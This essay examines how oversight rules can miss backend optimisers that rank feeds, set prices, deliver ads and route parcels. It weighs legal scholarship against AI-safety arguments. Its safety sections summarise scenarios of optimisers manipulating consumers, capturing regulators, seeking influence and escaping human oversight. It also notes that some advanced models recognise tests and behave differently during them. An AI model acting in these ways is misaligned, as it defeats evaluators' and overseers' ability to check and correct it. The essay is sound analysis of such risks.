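# Oversight of AI Systems That Shape Outcomes Without Anyone Reading Their Output

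## How AI systems change outcomes when nobody reads their output

A backend optimiser is software that repeatedly picks the option scoring best on a set goal and passes it to another system without a person reading it first. Social networks use this software to choose which posts appear at the top of a feed, retailers use it to set prices, advertising platforms use it to pick who sees an advertisement, and delivery firms use it to divide parcels among vans. Some of these programs contain large neural networks and others use decades-old statistical methods, but they follow much the same routine.

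An optimiser's objective is the measurable quantity its builders set it to raise or lower, such as clicks, revenue or delivery time. Its output is whatever it produces, such as a score, an order, a price or an assignment. The objective usually stands in for something the company cares about more but cannot measure quickly enough. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A platform may want advertising revenue, or contented users who keep coming back, but neither measure helps it decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time, does help because it can be measured afresh for every post shown. The choice of stand-in affects what users see. Before 2012 YouTube optimised for the click rate on the videos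 it showed people, and clickbait thumbnails took over the site. The company then switched to expected watch time.

Many rules meant to keep people in control of AI apply only when a certain condition is met, called an oversight trigger. One trigger is exposure, which means that a person directly sees or interacts with an AI system's output. The word "exposure" also appears in the EU's AI Act. Another trigger is a machine's decision about a particular individual, such as refusing them a loan. Other rules rely on a human in the loop, a person who must approve an output, or can stop it, before it takes effect.

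Each of these conditions concerns one output and the person who encounters it. But an optimiser that runs millions of times can also have an aggregate effect, which is a change that shows across many outputs but may not show in any one of them. For example, if a delivery firm's software gave one district the late slot slightly more often than its neighbour, no single delivery would look wrong, but the difference would show in a year of deliveries sorted by district.

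### Three situations

"Nobody reads the output" can describe three different situations, and a rule that fails in one of them may work perfectly well in another.

Sometimes one machine sends its output directly to another. For example, routing software divides the next day's parcels among delivery vans overnight and sends the plan to the sorting equipment. No manager or customer reads the plan. Customers notice only that the van now comes at six in the evening.

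People can see a feed or a price, but not the choice behind it. Someone who opens a social network reads the posts it shows them without seeing the posts it left out, the scores, or why one post ranked above another. Feeds therefore belong in this category, not with hidden systems whose output never reaches anyone.

A pattern in a system's outputs can also go unnoticed when somebody reads every output. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions refugee placement software that solves an optimisation problem and then suggests an allocation to a placement officer. This is not strictly a backend optimiser, because the officer reads the suggestion first. But an officer who handles cases one at a time may find each suggestion sensible without seeing where the software is sending people overall.

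The main example Ionescu and colleagues give is school choice. In 2009 researchers proposed a tool that learns from former pupils' results how a new pupil would probably do at each local high school. Families see the predictions and rank the schools, a matching procedure assigns the places, and the new pupils' results eventually go back into the data, creating a feedback loop. A school that would rather not take struggling pupils can give the ones it has very little support. Their results fall, the tool stops recommending the school to similar children, and fewer of them arrive. Ionescu and colleagues estimate that about 15 years passed before anyone described this loop. No family could have spotted it from its own child's predictions, and surveys had found most parents very satisfied with the tool. The finding comes from an economic model, and little is known about whether real schools behave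 this way.

### Inside a ranking pipeline

Researchers have lacked a common name for software that decides what people see, and have often used phrases like "the algorithm". Ionescu and colleagues propose "visibility allocation system" for any automated or semi-automated system that decides which data to present to a human user. The system starts with a set of alternatives, which may be posts, products, job applicants or refugees. It then selects and arranges alternatives for the user, taking into account the wishes and requirements of the people with a stake in the result.

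Choosing among alternatives can be broken down into two basic operations. A filter applies yes-or-no tests to every alternative and keeps those that pass. A sort gives every alternative a value and orders them by it. Together with a scoring function, these operations are enough to build most of the familiar tools, including search engines and recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items a user of an online service sees. This definition of a recommender system requires a human user, so it covers feeds and placement suggestions but not a routing plan that only a sorting machine receives.

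Facebook's feed follows this scheme closely. According to Meta's official description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system first gathers every post from a user's friends, pages and groups, except those flagged for breaking the site's rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Further models then predict what the user will do with each post, such as scroll past it or click through to a website. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score and orders the posts by that score, with some adjustment so that the user does not get one video after another. According to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, over 100 models make these predictions, and the system adds suggested posts and then advertisements after the ranking. Meta does this separately for more than two billion people, so employees could not read the feeds before they go out.

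X, formerly Twitter, works in a similar way. According to the description X published with its code, the system draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from a wider pool, then scores them using a weighted combination of predicted engagement. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, makes about sixty predictions for each, selects 50 posts and shows 35.

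The weights matter more than anything else in this arrangement, and the arithmetic is simple. For every post, the system multiplies the probability of each action by the weight of that action and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × like probability) + (reply weight × reply probability) + …

In a hypothetical example, a reader is fairly likely to like post A but unlikely to reply to it. The same reader is less likely to like post B but more likely to reply to it.

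| | Like probability | Reply probability | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with the reply weight at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Post A comes first when both weights are 1, but raising the reply weight to 10 puts post B first by a wide margin. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 2, and any higher value puts B first. Only the reply weight has changed. Nobody has edited or removed a post, and the reader's tastes are the same. The new weight applies to every feed on the service at once, and it reorders posts wherever a likeable one competes with one that people want to argue with.

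In the August code, as JOPR reports it, a reply had a weight of 5 and a like had a weight of 0.5, a ratio of ten to one. This doesn't mean that one reply counts as much as ten likes, because the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of past actions. Replies are rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score much.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study that asked 715 X users about their values and compared two of each user's feeds, one of posts from accounts they followed and one that X's software had selected. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be in the selected feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be a large part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds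 Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often reply to what annoys them, and the software appeared to learn more from replies than from more common actions.

Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, largely agreed. He told users that the reply prediction had been the biggest contributor to "ragebait", and that X had since given it a "15x boost" on posts by friends, which cut the ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for that reduction. Per JOPR, the code instead adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, making it four times as large, and does so only for original posts between people who follow each other. In the example above, under the August weights, post B would beat post A by 0.18 to 0.10. If A's author and the reader follow each other, A's score rises to 0.25 and it ranks first again.

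The study is also a good illustration of an aggregate effect. Anyone can see that a particular post is infuriating. Whether the feed leans towards infuriating posts is a different matter, and it took hundreds of people's feeds, set beside what those people said they valued, to find out. (How far such a lean changes minds is a further question, though an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, summarised in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), suggests that X's feed can shift political opinions.)

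Ranking weights also change often. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan pointed out that when Twitter first published its formula in 2023, it had to do so separately from the code because it adjusted the weights too often to keep them there. The weights were still changing in 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Peter Mick tracked the weight on a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. The weight on a like rose to 0.708 over the same period. An inspector who approved the August ranking would not have reviewed the one in use by December.

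It is also hard to infer effects from the weights. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that the increase in their reach could be smaller or larger. Reach depends on how users react to what they see and how the software then reacts to them. Only the company could measure the increase, by experiment.

### Prices, advertisements and assignments

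Pricing software ranks possible prices by expected profit, much as a feed ranks posts by expected engagement. It uses past sales, and often rivals' prices, to estimate how many people would buy at each price. Say an item costs a shop £6, and the software expects 100 buyers at £10, 85 at £11 and 60 at £12. The expected profits are £400, £425 and £360, so it sets the website price at £11. It then uses the sales at £11 in its next round of estimates. Shoppers see the £11 price, but not that the software also considered £10 or why it chose £11.

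Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser selected. Each time a user opens a page, the ads aimed at that user compete in an automatic auction. In a typical design, the platform multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond. If a shoe shop bids £2 for a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, its ad is worth 2p to the platform. If a college bids £1 and has a 3% chance, its ad is worth 3p and wins. Real auctions also adjust for factors such as ad quality. Two people in the same selected audience may therefore see quite different ads, without the advertiser or anyone at the platform having picked which ads each person saw.

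Assignment and routing systems choose a whole set of pairings at once, such as drivers with parcels, workers with shifts, or pupils with schools. Typically the software scores every possible pairing and looks for the combination with the lowest total that respects limits such as working hours. That combination can leave one of the parties worse off than another combination would. Suppose one driver is 2 minutes from parcel X and 3 from parcel Y, while a colleague is 4 minutes from X and 9 from Y. Sending the first driver to X and the colleague to Y takes 11 minutes in total, while the reverse takes 7. The software therefore gives the first driver the longer of his two possible trips, though nobody decided that he should have it. The same calculation can put the same driver or neighbourhood at a disadvantage day after day, and the pattern shows up only when someone adds up the results over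 many days.

In all of these systems, people set the objective and the limits, and the software then decides more individual cases than any staff could read. Oversight rules often apply only when a person is exposed to an output, a machine makes a decision about an individual, or a reviewer can intervene. Such rules may therefore miss these systems, though other laws or checks on the pattern of results might fill the gap.

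## The case that oversight misses these systems

No single author makes this case from start to finish. Legal scholars have supplied part of it and AI safety researchers the rest, and most of them had a wider range of technology in mind than backend optimisers. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Oversight rules apply only once a person reads an output, a machine decides about an individual, or a reviewer can step in.
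2. A backend optimiser can change what happens to people without any of these.
3. The harm is an aggregate effect, so no individual knows to complain about it.
4. Therefore the rules do not start where the harm arises.

The first premise is the most sweeping, because a single law that starts some other way would refute it as worded. People who hold it usually word it more carefully. Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) describes a legal system that "primarily focuses on individual rights and remedies", which leaves room for exceptions. The argument still holds if there are a few exceptions, but not if they cover feeds, prices, ads and assignments.

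### Harm that nobody has reason to report

Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, separates three kinds of harm. Her main example is facial recognition software that is biased against people of colour. A person who suffers discrimination because of the software suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these individual harms. Societal harm extends to people whose faces the software never scans, because everybody has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

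An aggregate effect can involve collective harm, societal harm or both, and the difference affects how it can be remedied. Suppose pricing software overcharges two million shoppers by 30p a week. Each loses £15.60 a year, and together they lose £31.2 million. This is a collective harm, and a court could in principle order the company to repay them. If a feed makes voters angrier before an election, the harm is societal, and there is no equivalent sum to repay.

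Smuha gives three reasons why the people affected may never complain. The first is that they don't know, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. In the earlier example of two neighbouring districts, suppose one gets the late slot for 52% of its parcels and the other for 48%. A household that gets 20 parcels a year can expect 10.4 late ones in the first district and 9.6 in the second, a difference of less than one parcel. Chance alone will move the count by two or more about half the time.

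Someone who does know may still find the loss too small to contest (the threshold problem). Hardly anyone would go to court for £15.60. Some people accept the practice because they benefit from it, which Smuha calls the egocentrism problem. A person who enjoys a feed has little reason to object to its effect on an election, while a neighbour who has never opened the app may be unable to show that the company has breached any of their rights.

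Societal harm also tends to appear late, usually only after many organisations have done the same thing. By then it can be very hard to say who caused it, because several suppliers may have built the parts of one system, several departments may have run it, and dozens of firms may have used something similar.

Pollution has much the same structure, so Smuha looks to EU environmental law for remedies that don't depend on a victim coming forward. As she describes it, authorities must assess the effects of large projects in advance and let the public comment. A European agency publishes independent data on the state of the environment. People can ask for environmental information and challenge some official decisions in court without showing that they have suffered personally. She proposes equivalents of all these measures for AI.

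The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act fell well short of that, in her view, although she welcomed its system of public enforcement. She made four main criticisms:

- The ban on manipulative AI required physical or psychological harm to an individual.
- The draft judged the risk of each system in isolation, ignoring what widespread use of many systems might add up to.
- The Commission could add to the list of high-risk systems, the categories that carry the Act's main duties, only for dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights.
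- Emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data were not on that list.

Citizens also had no right to complain to the national authority. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 addressed some of these points. For example, it lists emotion recognition as high-risk and allows anyone who suspects a breach to complain.

Smuha's argument has to be extended to cover backend optimisers. Her three examples are facial recognition, the targeting of voters and software that advises public officials, and each has an identifiable person at the receiving end. The knowledge gap is presumably wider when a routing plan goes straight to a sorting machine. It is less obvious that society as a whole has an interest in the order of parcels, though it may well have one in whether poor districts always come last. She also warns that many societal risks are not specific to AI and that a more general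 remedy may sometimes work better, so other laws may cover what AI law misses.

### Steering people by arranging their choices

Feeds and search results pose a different problem, since people do read them. Karen Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, asks what kind of power a company has when it arranges the options and leaves the choice to the user. A nudge, in the sense Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised, predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing their financial incentives. Putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is a nudge. A hypernudge is a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating.

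Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, ambulances included, and stays as it is. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver and, if the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position and the current traffic. That data can also change what the software suggests to other people. While a hump affects a car or two at a time, one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

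Yeung distinguishes this "decision guidance" from automated decisions, such as a payday lender's software refusing a loan. The distinction supports the first premise, because a rule that takes effect when a machine makes a decision does not apply when the user makes it. The usual fallback is notice and consent, where a company explains what it does with people's data and they agree. Yeung thinks this fails. One study she cites estimated that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Many privacy harms build up over hundreds of separate dealings, so no single agreement reveals them. Companies also find new uses for data that neither side could have foreseen. When Facebook altered nearly 700,000 people's feeds to test whether other people's emotions affected what they posted, it argued that they had consented by accepting its terms of service.

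The legal scholar Eric Goldman had argued that if one search engine manipulated its results, competitors would appear that served people better. Yeung replies that users can't switch away from a fault they don't know about, and that leaving out relevant information is "virtually impossible for affected users to detect". Figures she cites from 2015 indicate the scale of the omission, with the average Facebook user looking at 300 of the roughly 1,500 posts they could have seen each day.

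Yeung's reply succeeds against Goldman, but it doesn't show that omissions are impossible to detect. Outsiders can compare feeds, as the Stanford study of X did. Yeung also calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful without measuring how much they influence people, and a method of influence can reach millions of people while having little effect on each of them.

### Pursuing a measure until it stops matching the goal

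The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *What failure looks like* (2019) by looking at the objective being optimized. Someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error suits goals that are easy to measure over a short time, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Christiano therefore expects society to get steadily better at reducing reported crime, for example, without improving as much at preventing crime.

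He accepts that people can repair a bad measure for a while, as YouTube tried to do when it replaced clicks with watch time. But he expects the repairs to become too complicated for people to work out unaided. They would then need optimisers to make the repairs, and those optimisers would have measurable objectives of their own. People might never all agree at any one time that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

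The early part of this story needs no deceptive message. The later part does involve deception, since Christiano thinks the pursuit of profit would eventually mean mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. (He also describes a second danger, of AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is a different problem from a badly chosen measure.)

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) considers whole chains of companies rather than single measures. In its first story, firms adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside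 it. Each firm is roughly trying to produce as much as possible, and together they eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or with the banks automating and keeping up with the firms. The ending stays the same because competition pushes in the same direction no matter who takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

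Oversight fails in these stories for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone reads an output. In the first, the firms stop using ordinary currencies, so auditors have no paper trail. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. No one can build a legal case either, because the goods are plentiful and cheap, and antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, under which a case depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off. That standard would still cover some optimisers. Pricing agents built on language models, for instance, can arrive at high prices without being instructed to, and high prices count as a harm under the standard.

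Critch's stories show how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. They also don't explain why competition would push a firm whose software served its owners to abandon them, if that firm could join the same web and produce just as efficiently. The stories work only if looking after people is a competitive handicap, at least for most firms. Critch wants firms to have AI systems that care about human interests, but he thinks this has to go together with easing the competitive pressure.

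### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest version of the safety argument. It begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on human work and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably well off even when nobody is steering. For example, shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because their work is useful to somebody.

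If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken together. Workers lose their wages, and with them their power as customers and strikers. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do now. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose out to those that don't, and attempts at supervision may fail because the machines' work is "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". None of this requires an AI system to disobey. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can happen while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

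This is a forecast of a disempowerment that, by the paper's own account, had hardly begun, and it connects fairly loosely to present-day backend optimisers. The paper says people have already handed some decisions to product recommendation, trading and logistics software, but it calls this a small amount and says that individual humans still guide most economic activity. It also notes that labour's share of US national income had stayed at around 60% for over a century.

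Kulveit and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument. The first is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They reply that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others, so companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence the politicians and public opinion that might restrain them. The second is that governments, markets and culture keep each other in check. They answer that these connections can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one part of society may also move it to another. If the state supported everyone who had lost their wages, people would depend on the state just when it needed them least.

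Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a more thorough objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He credits the gradual scenarios with bringing the economy, politics and culture into a discussion that had been mostly about technology. But he thinks they still treat technology as the thing that drives history while people merely react. He says Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People act on their interpretation of events, as when customers who believe a bank is failing cause it to fail. Expecting powerful AI could set off serious social conflict long before the technology arrived, which would make smooth extrapolation impossible.

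Jedlička is right that the 2025 paper says little about organised resistance succeeding, but he goes too far in suggesting that it ignores resistance. It discusses boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution, and gives reasons why AI would weaken each. Neither side has measured how fast the opposing forces work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would help, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

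The objection is weaker for backend optimisers, because people can only resist what they have noticed. Users noticed ragebait on X, and the company says it acted to reduce it. Someone whose parcel arrives late has much less evidence of whether an optimiser caused the delay.

### Where the argument could fail

Each step in the numbered argument rests on an assumption. For the first premise, it is that the rules that matter are the ones about AI and individual rights. Competition, consumer and discrimination law are older and mostly apply regardless of what technology a company uses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole, and no individual has to complain first. If laws like these reach backend optimisers in practice, the premise is false for those systems.

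The second premise is true of many systems, but it describes a choice that companies have made. A person who can't read two billion feeds could still approve the objective, the limits and the results of a trial before launch. Whether that would help depends on what the person can see, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this varies with the type of system. COMPAS, a tool some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is hard to examine mainly because its maker keeps the method secret, so disclosure could fix the problem. Disclosure may not be enough for the most advanced AI models, since some of them can recognise a test and behave differently during it. These are one analyst's judgements of six cases. Much pricing and routing software is probably closer to COMPAS. Even with access, people may not judge a system well, and Ben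 Green, a critic of human oversight policies, argues that they often can't do the checking such policies expect of them.

The third premise contains two claims. The first is that the aggregate effect does harm, but a real pattern can be trivial or even beneficial. The second is that nobody knows to complain. That may be true of an isolated customer, but drivers compare their pay, rival firms watch prices, and journalists and academics collect data.

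Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on no one checking the overall results. An outcome audit checks them by looking at the pattern of results a system causes instead of at single outputs. In the delivery example, one household can't detect the difference between 52% and 48%. An auditor with 10,000 deliveries from each district would find about 5,200 late ones in the first and 4,800 in the second, and chance would typically move each total by only about 50. But the auditor needs the records and has to work out whether the software or something else, such as traffic, caused the difference. Some outcomes, such as anger or distrust, are also harder to count than late deliveries.

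The two sides therefore disagree about four matters of fact.

| Point in dispute | What would count against the argument | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Authorities enforce duties on these systems without needing a reader, an individual decision or a reviewer | Cases fail because nobody can show exposure, a decision or a personal loss |
| Size of effect | Changing the objective or switching the optimiser off makes little difference to people | The same experiments find large or lasting differences |
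| What reviewers can see | Reviewers who know the objective and the trial results catch harmful patterns | Reviewers with the same information approve harmful systems anyway |
| Audits of results | Auditors find harmful patterns and companies or regulators correct them | Auditors can't get the records, or can't separate the software's effect from other causes |

Some of these points matter more than others. If the law already covers backend optimisers and authorities enforce it, the argument fails even if human reviewers are useless. If the effects turn out to be tiny, the gap in the rules may exist but matter little. Evidence about present-day feeds and prices bears more on the legal version of the argument than on the forecasts of Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues. Those forecasts concern economies that have handed over far more decisions, so a small effect now wouldn't refute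 them.

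## The case that existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough reject the first premise of that argument, because very little business law depends on whether anyone read anything. Two firms that agree to fix prices break competition law whether they do it in person or through software. A carmaker can owe compensation for brakes that fail even if no one inspected the car. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral, meaning that they apply to what a business does and the results, whatever tools it uses.

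Four bodies of law matter most here.

| Body of law | What a claimant generally has to show | Where a case against an optimiser may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | An agreement between rivals, or abuse of a dominant position | Each firm's software raised prices separately |
| Discrimination | Intent or, in some fields, an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group | The people who lose out share no protected trait |
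| Consumer protection | A misleading or unfair practice | Customers dislike the practice, but it breaks no existing standard |
| Product liability | A defect that injured someone or damaged property | The only loss is time or money |

The absence of a human reader is not a defence under any of these laws. Public enforcement also answers Smuha's point that people won't contest a loss as small as £15.60 a year, since they don't have to if an authority can sue for all of them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be serious enough to count as unfair.

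### Judging a system by its results

The American doctrine of disparate impact fits backend optimisers best. It prohibits practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended that effect. Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which a unanimous Supreme Court condemned "built-in headwinds" unrelated to the ability to do a job. She also describes a trucking company that settled in 2021 over a test that kept women out of driving jobs. The company had no evidence that the test measured anything the job required, and many of the women had driven trucks successfully before.

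On this reasoning, discrimination law would apply to an optimiser whether or not a manager read its results. Suppose a warehouse's software offers the best-paid shifts to 300 of 500 men (60%) and 210 of 500 women (42%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's. A rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, written for decisions such as hiring and promotion, treats anything below 80% as evidence of an adverse impact. The employer would then have to show that whatever the software was selecting for was related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, it could lose if it refused to adopt a fairer method that worked as well.

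### What US regulators promised in 2023

In April 2023 four US officials publicly committed to this reasoning. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to such systems "just as they apply to other practices". The signatories led the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Burrows chaired, and the FTC. They defined automated systems to include software that automates workflows, which would cover a routing program. They also repeated the CFPB's position that a lender can't excuse a breach on the grounds that its technology is too complex, opaque or new. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in the FTC's press release, "There is no AI exemption to the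 laws on the books". Bloomberg Law reported that nine agencies made a similar pledge a year later.

The 2023 statement had no legal force, and most of its examples involve an identifiable person with a decision to contest, such as a tenant, a borrower or a job applicant. One sanction it mentions, forcing firms to destroy algorithms, was a punishment for collecting training data improperly and had little to do with the algorithms' results. The FTC did act on results when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition to catch shoplifters, saying that the system had wrongly flagged many women and people of colour. But Rite Aid's staff received those alerts and acted on them. The examples show that existing law can apply to AI, but the statement offers little evidence on whether it covers software whose output nobody reads.

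### The cost of covering everything

The second half of the case is about cost. Most backend optimisation probably saves time, fuel or money and does no harm. A delivery firm that spends £1 million a year on fuel might save 3%, or £30,000, by using routing software. If a new law required £40,000 a year of documentation and human review, the firm would lose money by keeping the software. It would stop using the software and burn £30,000 more fuel a year, without making anyone safer. A fixed requirement falls hardest on small users, because a firm a hundred times larger would save £3 million and barely notice the £40,000.

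Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor in Portugal, makes a related complaint about the EU's AI Act in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the deadline for many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Ebers (2024) argues that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis, duplicates existing rules and defines AI too broadly. A broad enough definition would cover even the simplest optimisers.

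Raposo objects that the Act is too strict, but in the summary of a 2022 talk, published by the University of Oslo (2022), she also warned that the draft might protect people less well than its drafters intended and did not properly safeguard the rights of those affected. A law can be expensive and still fail to protect people as intended, so adding duties does not necessarily add protection.

Estimates of the savings are hard to apply to optimisers. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Commission presented its wider Digital Omnibus as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, but that package also covers privacy, cookies and data sharing.

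A good example of a rule catching harmless software, though one from privacy law, is the EU requirement for consent before a company reads information from someone's device. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, describes a draft exemption for fraud prevention that member states circulated in May 2026. The exemption covered only the "security of the interface", but most fraud checks protect the service behind it. A lawyer quoted in the paper concluded that fraudsters would usually have to consent before a company could act against them. ICLE wants exemptions for low-risk uses and a compulsory check that regulators' guidance is proportionate.

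However, the privacy law ICLE complains about is itself broad and largely technology-neutral. Barczentewicz objects that regulators have interpreted it into a "law of everything". The more widely such a law applies, the more harmless software it burdens, so supporters of relying on existing law can't assume that it is the cheap option. The cost argument is strongest against a duty on every optimiser, which few people propose, and much weaker against a duty limited to, say, the largest platforms.

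### Detecting the result

A law about results works only if somebody can see the results. Even under a well-drafted law, the household with 10 late parcels a year has no case to bring. Chopra and colleagues conceded that many systems are "black boxes", which makes it harder for developers, businesses and individuals to know whether a system is fair.

Supporters can reply that claimants only need records of what the software did, not an understanding of how it works, and courts and regulators can order companies to hand those records over. EU lawmakers have also made it easier for companies to check their own systems for bias. An employer can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, and the 2026 amendments let companies use sensitive data, where strictly necessary, to detect bias in systems outside the high-risk categories too.

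That reply holds only if the records exist. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift with an AI system designed to detect imminent collisions and trigger the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system doesn't recognise a person, and the brake never engages. The detector sends its output straight to the brake, so no human reviewer could have intervened in time. Product law should handle this case easily, because it involves a machine and a possible injury. But without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault.

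The EU has partly adopted the existing-law approach for machinery. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the older law on machines. Ståhl and Romani object mainly to the interim period, when manufacturers can follow technical standards but no legislation guarantees the protection. Their objection is compatible with using product law in the long run, but it suggests that product law needs a duty to keep records, which is a much smaller addition than a human reviewer.

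### Proving intent or agreement

Even a visible result may not be enough to establish liability. Most of competition law requires a claimant to prove an agreement between rivals, and much of discrimination law requires intent. Software has no intentions in the legal sense, and the people who told it to minimise delivery costs may have wanted only that.

Supporters answer that much of the law doesn't require intent. A company can mislead customers without meaning to, and a product can be defective without anyone having been careless. Courts can also infer an agreement from circumstances, such as rivals knowingly handing their data to the same supplier. This answers the objection for several kinds of harm, but not for results that no legislature has made unlawful. If the software always serves one district last, the residents have a discrimination claim only if the pattern follows a protected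 trait such as race. A feed that leaves its users angrier may break none of the laws in the table, although the EU does place separate risk duties on the largest platforms. Someone who believes existing law is enough can accept this and reasonably say that elected lawmakers should decide which patterns are wrong before anyone polices them, but that means admitting that existing law doesn't cover those harms.

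### The retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact liability, the US doctrine that best fits optimisers, has lost most of its federal support. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order that made it US policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told every agency to give its enforcement low priority. He also required the heads of all four bodies behind the 2023 statement to review their pending cases, agencies to review existing court-approved settlements, and the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

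Trump argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, which is itself discrimination. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified effects and protects workers of every race and sex. An employer with a valid test has a defence, so the pressure to balance numbers should be weaker than Trump suggests. A cautious employer might still balance them to avoid a lawsuit.

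The agencies acted on the order over the following year and a half:

- **Housing.** In September 2025 the housing department, HUD, put claims of intentional discrimination first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. HUD (2026) then proposed in January to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts.
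- **Federally funded programmes.** The Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over unintended effects under this law, so little is left of it for that purpose in programmes the department funds.
- **Credit.** The CFPB decided in April 2026 that the main fair-lending statute doesn't cover unintended effects at all. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that this was a first in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The rule took effect on July 21.
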